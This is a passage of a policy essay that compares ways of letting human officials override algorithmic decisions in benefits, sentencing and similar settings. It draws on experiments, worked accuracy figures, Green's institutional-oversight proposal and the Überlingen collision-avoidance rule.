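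The problem extends beyond benefits. Huq reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from the community, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and returned to human choices, which found far fewer of them. People may have had good reasons to distrust the city, but the change probably harmed households whose bad pipes stayed in the ground longer.

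Human decisions also make it harder to treat like cases alike. If two equally qualified claimants see different officials, each with an independent 12% chance of error, there is a 21% chance that only one gets the benefit. That chance would be somewhat lower if officials tended to find the same cases hard. A machine that gives the same output for the same file would treat both claimants identically.

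Evidence from American sentencing suggests that the problem is real. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, according to studies that Huq cites. Some of the studies also found larger racial disparities. The increase might partly reflect judges' attention to facts that the guidelines ignored, but Huq doubts it.

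Consistency is only part of fairness, because a machine that wrongly refuses one claimant will also refuse everyone with an identical file. But supporters of individual justice still have to explain why the result can fairly depend on which official handles the file. They can honestly answer that each official considered the case on its merits, but that will not satisfy the claimant who lost.

### A request for a human and an override nobody asked for

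A person's right to ask for a human decision and an official's power to override the machine distribute risk differently, though much of the debate treats them as the same thing. If the claimant asks for an official to decide instead of the machine, she raises her own risk of a wrong refusal from 3% to 12%. She may think a hearing is worth that risk, and people are often allowed to take risks with their own interests. But if the machine rightly awards her the benefit and an official overrides it because she looks well, she suffers from the official's error without having asked for a human decision.

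The arguments for a human decision differ in whether they support offering one on request or requiring one in every case. A claimant can use or give up her right to a hearing, so that right favours letting her ask for a human. Role-reversibility concerns who may legitimately judge citizens, and seems to require a human judge even for people who would prefer a machine. This requirement is much harder to defend to a qualified claimant who would have been better off with the machine. Accountability requires somebody to answer for the decision on her claim, which an official can do without changing decisions that nobody disputes.

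The person who asks for a human decision does not always bear the risk of a mistake. In the example, a person who does not qualify has a 3% chance of getting the benefit from the machine and a 12% chance from an official. People who know they do not qualify therefore have a good reason to ask for an official, and the public pays if they succeed. If a review cannot make a claimant's position worse, she also risks nothing by waiting for the machine to refuse her and then asking for one.

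Other people can bear the cost in several ways:

- *Delay.* If each hearing takes two hours, 1,000 requests use up 2,000 hours of officials' time, and other claimants wait longer unless the agency hires more staff.
- *Money or places.* A wrong award costs public money. If places are limited, as they are in nurseries and social housing, it also takes a place from someone with a better claim.
- *Danger.* A defendant who persuades a judge to overrule a correct risk assessment may go on to attack someone. A parent who persuades a caseworker to close a child protection case may be taking a risk with the child's safety.

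A right to ask for a human decision is easiest to defend when the person asking bears most of the risk, as when a patient wants a doctor to decide on their treatment. It is hardest to defend when a mistake would endanger someone who had no say in the request.

### What people prefer in experiments

Public attitudes matter to this debate partly because, according to research that Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite, people are more willing to obey the law if they think its procedures are fair. Huq notes that other researchers have recently challenged the evidence for this. But surveys often don't measure what people think of decisions by an algorithm. For example, a 2018 Accenture survey found that most patients preferred treatment by a doctor in person to virtual care.

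Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested the question more directly. In their larger experiment, conducted in 2021, 5,086 Americans read about John Smith, a defendant who was denied bail. The researchers randomised whether a judge or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand how the decision was made. In hearings with the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words as input for the algorithm. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The averages below are calculated from the published estimates.

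| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

Participants preferred the human judge, but they rated the algorithm higher when it held a hearing. There was no clear evidence that a hearing raised ratings less for the algorithm than for the judge. Making the decision easy to follow raised ratings about as much as a hearing did. Together, the two improvements raised ratings by roughly as much as using an algorithm lowered them, so an algorithm that offers both may seem about as fair as a judge who offers neither, but it would still seem less fair than a judge who offers both.

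The results were similar in an earlier experiment with 1,710 people, which also covered a refund for a damaged camera and a prison sentence for manslaughter. The preference for a human was not detectably stronger for the prison sentence than for the refund, although sentencing involves far more moral judgment than checking a camera lens for a smudge.

To find out why participants preferred the human, the researchers asked what they thought of each decision-maker. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for an estimated 29% of the difference in perceived fairness, and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John had a chance to speak for 2%. This suggests that many people want a human because they expect a better decision. But the estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers could not test, and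 a substantial part of the preference remains unexplained.

People's views of a decision also depend on the reasons given for it. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate decisions on a refugee's transfer, a nursery place and a university application. Some participants saw only the result. Others also saw a statement that it followed the applicable regulations, a general list of criteria, or an explanation of how the criteria applied to this applicant. Explanations about the individual applicant improved the ratings most, and improved them more for automated decisions than for human ones. This narrowed the gap between the two and in some cases effectively closed it. People who say they want individual treatment may therefore accept it from a machine, at least when a refusal comes with reasons specific to the applicant.

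Preferences also vary with the setting. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions to purely human ones in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement.

Recent experiments suggest that adding a human makes people more comfortable even if the human does very little. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged decisions by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who considered an algorithm's recommendation. The human review could be thorough or brief (NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*), and even minimal review removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human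 judges, but rated human judges who worked with AI about the same as human judges working alone.

Public approval of human involvement may not show that the human protects people. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. An agency could win approval by hiring someone to glance at each disability claim, even though that person would not give claimants a real hearing and might make decisions worse. Human involvement fully reassured White and conservative participants but only partly reassured Black liberals, so an average can hide people who do not trust a human sign-off.

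It is less clear whether people would still want a human if they knew that officials were right 88% of the time and the algorithm 97%. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia told participants that both the judge and the algorithm could predict risk "to a very high degree of accuracy", but gave no figures. Participants still tended to think the algorithm was less accurate, so they may not have believed the description. The researchers suggest that published accuracy figures could eventually shrink or remove the fairness gap.

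Some evidence suggests that people may still prefer human decisions when they know an algorithm is more accurate. Henning and Langenbach note that algorithm aversion often persists when people can see that the algorithm performs better, and participants in the lie detection experiment overrode a system they knew to be accurate. Neither finding shows what people would choose if their own benefit were at stake.

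A better test would ask people to choose between the official and the machine for their own disability claim, and randomise whether they saw the accuracy figures and whether each option included a hearing. If seeing the figures led most people to choose the machine, that would suggest they mainly wanted a correct result. If they chose it only when it also came with a hearing, they would seem to want a say as well. People who still chose the official would be giving up a known amount of accuracy for a human decision, and a right to ask for one would matter to them even if they were a small minority.

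## Override rules compared by accuracy and by protection of the individual

An agency that keeps people involved still has to decide who may override the machine, in which cases and after what procedure. The choice of rule can matter more than the reviewers' skill. Suppose a benefits agency's machine grants 70,000 applications and refuses 30,000, and 2,000 decisions of each kind are wrong. Its reviewers override 60% of the wrong decisions they examine and 10% of the right ones.

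### The same reviewers under two rules

Under the first rule, reviewers check every case and can override any decision. They correct 2,400 errors but reverse 9,600 right decisions. Under the second rule, they re-examine a refusal only when the applicant asks. If 800 wrongly refused people and 1,400 rightly refused people ask, the reviewers correct 480 errors and reverse 140 right decisions, a net gain of 340 right decisions.

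| | Machine alone | Standing power, every case | Review on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 0 | 100,000 | 2,200 |
| Qualified people refused | 2,000 | 7,600 | 1,520 |
| Unqualified people paid | 2,000 | 3,600 | 2,140 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 88.8% | 96.3% |

The reviewers are equally skilled under both rules, but the machine is wrong in 36% of the refusals that people dispute, compared with 4% of all its outputs. According to the override formula, these reviewers improve accuracy when more than one in seven of the outputs they review is wrong.

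The standing power also does more harm to the people it is supposed to protect. It nearly quadruples the number of qualified people who go without the benefit, because reviewers overturn 6,800 correct awards to people who had not asked for a human decision.

An agency that worries mainly about wrong refusals could let reviewers check every refusal and change it to an award, but not change awards to refusals. Under this rule, 800 qualified people would go without the benefit, 4,800 unqualified people would receive it, and accuracy would be 94.4%. The rule is better than review on request if a wrong refusal is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a wrong award, but it requires 30,000 reviews instead of 2,200.

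### When wrongly refused people do not ask

The gain from review on request depends on who asks for it. In the next table, the number of rightly refused people who ask is fixed at 1,400, while the share of the 2,000 wrongly refused people who ask varies.

| Share of wrongly refused people who ask | Errors corrected | Right refusals overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,200 | 140 | +1,060 |
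| 40% | 480 | 140 | +340 |
| 20% | 240 | 140 | +100 |
| 10% | 120 | 140 | −20 |

The gain disappears when fewer than about 12% ask for review. Green objects that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people already harmed by a decision, many of whom have neither the means nor the knowledge to use it. Green gives no figures on who asks, so the shares in the table are assumptions. Even if 40% ask, 1,200 wrongly refused people never do, and reviewers turn down another 320 who do.

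Correctly refused people may also be more likely to ask for a review if their cases are borderline or sympathetic, and reviewers may find these cases harder to turn down. If reviewers overturned 34% of these correct refusals instead of 10%, the gain of 340 would disappear. But someone who brings a missing payslip makes the machine's error much easier to see. An agency can encourage such requests by stating in the refusal letter which facts the machine used.

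### Dividing cases between people and the machine

Another way to avoid harmful overrides is to give each case either to the machine or to a person, as Agarwal and colleagues recommended for chest X-rays. The Swedish mammography trial used a related method, in which a score determined how many radiologists read each image.

Dividing cases between officials and the machine works only if the agency can tell which cases the machine is likely to get wrong. Suppose the agency sends 5,000 cases to officials who are right 85% of the time, so they make 750 errors. If the machine would have been wrong in 30% of those cases, it would have made 1,500 errors, and using officials reduces the total by 750. If the machine would have been wrong in only the usual 4%, it would have made 200 errors, and using officials increases the total by 550.

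In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested a milder version, in which a person makes every decision but sees the algorithm's advice only some of the time. In their experiment, 1,096 online participants each estimated how likely 50 defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. A second program compared each participant's first estimate with the algorithm's and showed the advice only when it was likely to help, which was 37% of the time.

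The researchers scored each estimate by how close it came to what the defendant did, where 1 was a perfect score. Participants averaged 0.622 with selective advice, 0.578 when they always saw the advice, and 0.560 with no advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.60. On a second measure, which penalises large errors more heavily, selective advice again beat constant advice, but the algorithm alone did slightly better than both.

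Participants accepted 74% of the selective advice and only 31% of the constant advice. Rarity seems to explain much of the difference, because they also accepted 68% of advice that appeared at random times. But random advice gave no better scores than constant advice, so the timing mattered too. With selective advice, participants wrongly rated fewer defendants as risky (23% instead of 38%) but missed more of those who broke their release terms (51% instead of 42%), so a court that cared most about missed offences might prefer constant advice.

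### Two people against the machine

*Hybrid confirmation trees* involve a person in every case but make overrides harder. A person and the machine first judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the machine's answer. Overriding the machine therefore takes two people who independently disagree with it.

In the illustrative agency, suppose each person disagrees with 60% of the machine's wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. If the two people's mistakes are independent, they will both reject 36% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the right ones. Requiring both to agree on an override therefore corrects 1,440 errors and spoils 960 right decisions, which raises accuracy by about half a percentage point, to 96.5%. Letting one person override alone would lower accuracy by 7.2 points.

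That result is fragile because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. The first person wrongly rejects 9,600 correct outputs. The gain disappears if the second person agrees with more than 15% of those rejections, rather than the assumed 10%.

*Beyond AI advice* gives a formula for the simplest case, where all judgments are independent. If each person is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, the accuracy of the procedure simplifies to

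2*hm* + *h*² − 2*h*²*m*

The procedure therefore beats the machine only if *m* is below *h*²/(*h*² + (1 − *h*)²), the chance that two people who agree are right. This limit is about 94% when people are right 80% of the time, and about 84% when they are right 70% of the time.

The researchers tested the procedure on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the machine's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the machine disagreed with the first person and was right, the second person sided with the machine 71% of the time, whereas people who saw its advice accepted it 34% of the time.

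There are three reasons for caution. First, the researchers recombined judgments from earlier experiments, so nobody has yet shown that the procedure works as well in an office. Second, where advised people did worse than the machine alone, the procedure narrowed the gap but didn't necessarily close it. Third, when the machine was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than advised people, because the second person often made the same mistake as the machine.

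The procedure also does badly when people are close to guessing. On fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time and the machine 87%, some forms of advice with explanations gave better results than the procedure. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) add in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that the procedure is less accurate than the machine alone when the machine is stronger than people and its judgments closely resemble theirs. In their comparison, the procedure matched or beat a majority vote of three people with 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. That saving is of little use to an agency that would otherwise assign one official to each case, because the procedure needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases in the ten datasets.

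Requiring two people to agree makes less sense for disputed refusals. If both had to reject the machine's output, the gain from review on request would fall from 340 to 274, because so many of the disputed refusals are wrong. Allowing a further appeal would instead raise the gain to 406, if everyone whom the first reviewer turned down asked a second, independent reviewer.

### Recommendations that allow for what staff know

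An agency can change the algorithm's recommendations instead of the override rules. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) argues that the best prediction is not always the best advice, because people follow advice in some cases and not others.

In their experiment, 1,083 online participants each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew the job each person had applied for, while the algorithm's only input was the person's personality type. All the engineers, 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants were good. Participants knew these proportions, so they didn't need advice about engineers.

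One version of the algorithm made the best predictions it could for all applicants. Another left engineers out and gave the best advice for everyone else, so it advised against one personality type that the first version recommended hiring. Two other versions gave no advice on personality types for which the participant's own information was a better guide.

| Advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|
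| None | 69.5% |
| Best predictions for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best predictions, with no advice on some types | 78.8% |
| Best advice for applicants other than engineers | 81.6% |
| Best advice for applicants other than engineers, with no advice on some types | 80.1% |

The last three versions all produced synergy, because teams using them scored above 76%, the most any algorithm could have scored alone. Participants given the most successful version rejected its advice 26% of the time, compared with 20% for those given the best predictions. Participants in the first group were mostly right to do so, because they hired engineers whom the algorithm had advised against.

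The experiment gave people unusually clear private information. It also did not test overriding a much stronger machine, since the job and the personality type were equally useful for judging applicants. Real agencies seldom know exactly what their staff know. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest using records of unaided decisions to focus the algorithm on cases where people tend to make mistakes.

For a benefits agency, this could mean training the algorithm for applicants whose circumstances an interview rarely clarifies. But the method allows some bad advice by design, in cases where staff should know better. If new or overworked staff accept that advice, the people in those cases will be worse off than under an ordinary algorithm. Understanding the algorithm also matters. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 got a question about their algorithm wrong, and the benefits were clear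 only among those who answered correctly.

### Limits on who may override, and how often

An agency could also give the power to override only to people who have used it well. About 10% of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm, so such people exist, but the agency has to distinguish skill from luck. A reviewer whose overrides are no better than coin tosses has a one-in-four chance of getting at least 60% right over 20 checked overrides. Over 100, the chance falls to about 3%, but in an agency with 200 such reviewers, about six would still look skilled.

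Checking 100 overrides for each reviewer also requires 100 known outcomes, which may be impossible to obtain because of the selective labels problem. The agency could instead test staff on old cases with established answers.

A tie-breaker never sees the machine's advice, so they need only good unaided judgment, which is easier to test. *Beyond AI advice* ranked people in five of its datasets by their unaided accuracy. When one of the weakest people judged first and one of the strongest broke ties, the result was 17 points more accurate than when the weaker person was given the machine's advice. When the tie-breaker was one of the weakest, the procedure did slightly worse than advice. An agency with a few excellent caseworkers should therefore probably use them to settle disagreements. All applicants would then have the same access to them, which they wouldn't if only some caseworkers could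 override the machine.

An agency could also limit the number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who may override a rule only a fixed number of times. The caseworker should use an override only when its benefit now exceeds the expected benefit of saving it. With one override and two cases left, for example, the benefit in the first case must exceed the average benefit expected from saving the override for the second, including the chance that overriding there would bring no benefit. Caseworkers should wait if a few cases offer enormous benefits, but use their overrides early if the benefits are all similar.

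The model doesn't show that such a budget would raise accuracy, because it assumes that caseworkers never mistake a harmful override for a helpful one. In the illustrative agency, a cap of 2,000 overrides would reduce the damage. But if reviewers used them on a random selection of the cases they now override, they would still reverse 1,600 correct decisions and fix only 400 errors.

A cap on overrides also makes protection depend on timing, because a caseworker could use up the year's overrides before a family with an urgent need arrives in the last month. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, caseworkers departed from the usual assignments most often on Mondays and early in the financial year, and more often when housing places had just become free. Those caseworkers had no formal cap, and staffing schedules could explain some of the pattern.

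### Recorded reasons and audits

Requiring reviewers to write down a reason may deter careless overrides. Suppose the illustrative agency accepts only reasons that someone can verify, such as a signed job contract or a mistaken identity. If this halves corrective overrides and cuts harmful ones by nine tenths, reviewers will correct 1,200 errors and overturn 960 correct decisions, a small net gain of 240. If it halves both kinds, they will still overturn four times as many correct decisions as the errors they fix. Green lists written justification and a supervisor's approval among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate, so nobody knows which result is more likely.

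The Swedish employment data are somewhat encouraging, because overrides based on a job that was about to start were usually right. The data also show why an agency should check each type of reason against later outcomes, since a reason can sound just as sensible to a supervisor when it predicts nothing.

A small audit can detect a serious problem. In the illustrative agency, only 20% of overrides under the standing power are corrective, and checking a random sample of about 250 overrides would estimate that share to within roughly five percentage points. The audit should also cover some of the outputs that reviewers accepted.

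Asking reviewers to record a view before they see the recommendation may make their reasons more independent. In a simulation of welfare decisions, *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* found that showing the recommendation first lowered the share of errors that reviewers corrected in routine cases by 17 to 43 percentage points. The reviewers were language models, so for people this is only a hypothesis.

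### Green's case for institutional oversight

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm before anyone discusses who may override it. Of the 41 policies Green surveyed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches give people a job they generally cannot do, and that the promise of human oversight makes bad algorithms seem acceptable.

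A wrongful arrest in Detroit illustrates the second flaw. Police arrested a Black man after a face recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the police leadership and the companies that supplied the system more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use it.

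Green finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it is not allowed to change any sentence.

Green's alternative, *institutional oversight*, has two stages. First, the agency must show in writing that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that any planned human oversight works. It should test the oversight in experiments, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Second, the public or an elected body must approve the plan. Green models this stage on a 2018 rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get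 the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

The right arrangement depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green would ban some uses, such as police face recognition, however accurate the system is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |
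| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |

Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Most of the evidence on strong algorithms supports this.

The first flaw, that people cannot oversee algorithms, is less universal than Green suggests. In the Colorado child protection trial, Grimon and Mills found that staff who saw the score produced smaller gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, gender and social class than a simulated rule that used the algorithm alone. The result does not count against Green's proposal, which asks agencies to provide trials like this one.

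A second reply is that oversight fails because agencies arrange it badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for effective oversight, including training with outputs that staff know to be wrong and a guarantee that staff's careers will not suffer if overriding slows their work. These conditions could also lead staff to reject more correct outputs, so the agency would still have to test the result.

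*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, suggests that accuracy is sometimes the wrong standard. It accepts that discretion can do harm where good decisions depend mostly on accurate predictions, but argues that advising also depends on trust and personal connection. Green's table allows for this, since advising would count as a decision that needs much discretion.

Green's proposal has two weaknesses. It requires evidence that an algorithm improves human decisions but no equally strong evidence that unaided people decide well. If officials alone make many more mistakes than the algorithm, waiting for evidence about the algorithm also harms people. Public approval may be a poor test, because in the experiments on fairness, even minimal human review reassured most people. A council could therefore approve the superficial oversight that Green wants to end.

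Institutional oversight also does little for someone a well-tested system has wrongly refused. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the central question is whether that person can understand, question and reshape the decision, not only whether the official uses good judgment. A right to review on request would meet part of this demand and is compatible with Green's two stages.

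### Pilots and the collision alarm

Most airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes dangerously close, issues an instruction to climb or descend. If an air traffic controller gives the pilot a different instruction at the same moment, an aviation rule gives the system's instruction priority.

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany, and the controller noticed late. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, while their collision-avoidance system signalled them to climb. They followed the controller. The Boeing's crew also descended, following their own system, and the aircraft collided (FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*). All 71 people on board died, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004),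 the official German investigation.

Under training guidance from 1997, pilots were already supposed to follow the system in such a conflict. The main change after Überlingen was in the force of the rule. In a letter in August 2002, the UN's aviation agency urged governments to make sure that airlines' manuals and training required pilots to follow the system (ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002)). The agency was also responding to an earlier near collision over Japan. Current British rules require pilots to follow the system's instruction immediately, even if it contradicts the controller's, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction (UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*).

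Ranking the machine first makes sense here because its instruction comes only 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, which leaves little time to weigh two opinions. The controller also may not know that the system has given an instruction. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends, and a pilot who overrides one system can make both ineffective.

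The rule has exceptions. Pilots need not follow an instruction that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, dangerous wind or the ground take priority. ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* also preserves the captain's "best judgement and full authority" to avoid a collision. But the same text warns that an aircraft the pilot can see may not be the one that triggered the alarm, so what looks to the pilot like a broken-leg case may be a mistake.

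The rule also means that neither the pilot nor the controller has to override the system to avoid blame. Once a pilot reports following the system, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre.

A benefits agency could adopt the structure of this rule by making the machine's output the default and listing a few facts that justify departing from it. It should not adopt the rule's urgency, because a disability claim rarely has to be settled in 35 seconds and its outcome doesn't depend on a coordinated response to another claim. Unlike aircraft passengers, claimants can also be heard before or after the decision.

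### The designs compared

The accuracy figures in the table below are for the illustrative agency, whose machine alone is right 96% of the time. A mass error is a fault that affects many cases at once.

| Design | Accuracy | Protection against mass error | Hearing for the individual | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing power on every case | 88.8% | Good if reviewers have other evidence and someone acts on patterns | Possible in every case | 100,000 reviews |
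| Review on request | 96.3%; below 96% if few wrongly refused people ask | Partial: a surge in requests can reveal wrong refusals but not wrong awards | For those who ask | 2,200 reviews |
| Cases divided between people and machine | Higher if the agency can identify the machine's weak cases | Weak in cases the machine keeps | Only in cases that officials decide | Depends on the officials' share |
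| Independent judgments with a tie-breaker | 96.5% if reviewers' mistakes are independent; can fall below 96% if they are not | Good as a warning, because disagreements rise; weaker at correcting errors | Possible in every case | 112,000 judgments |
| Advice designed around staff knowledge | Better than person or machine in one experiment | Weak if staff stop correcting bad advice | Possible in every case | 100,000 decisions, plus research on staff behaviour |
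| Overrides only by people with a good record | Untested; depends on identifying them | Limited, since few people can intervene | Only if claimants can reach those people | Many checked outcomes per reviewer |
| Recorded reasons with audits | Untested | Good if audits sample all decisions | None unless combined with review | Staff time for reasons, plus the audit |
| Machine first, with listed exceptions | Depends on the list | Weak unless signs of a fault are on the list | Limited to the listed facts | Low if exceptions are rare |

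The tie-breaker design gives a strong warning of a fault. The first person would normally disagree with the machine in 12% of cases, but in 35% if a fault made half of all outputs wrong. However, an agency could get the same warning from a random sample of cases, without paying for a human judgment in every one.

Review on request and a random audit complement each other particularly well. Requests bring in facts that only the applicant knows, but they miss wrong awards and people who never ask. An audit of 1,000 random decisions would normally find about 40 errors, including both wrong awards and wrong refusals, and about 80 if the machine's error rate doubled. Together, review on request and the audit would require 3,200 human assessments instead of 100,000. If the audit found that more than one output in seven was wrong, the agency could suspend the machine or temporarily give its reviewers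 the standing power to override, which would start to improve accuracy at that error rate.
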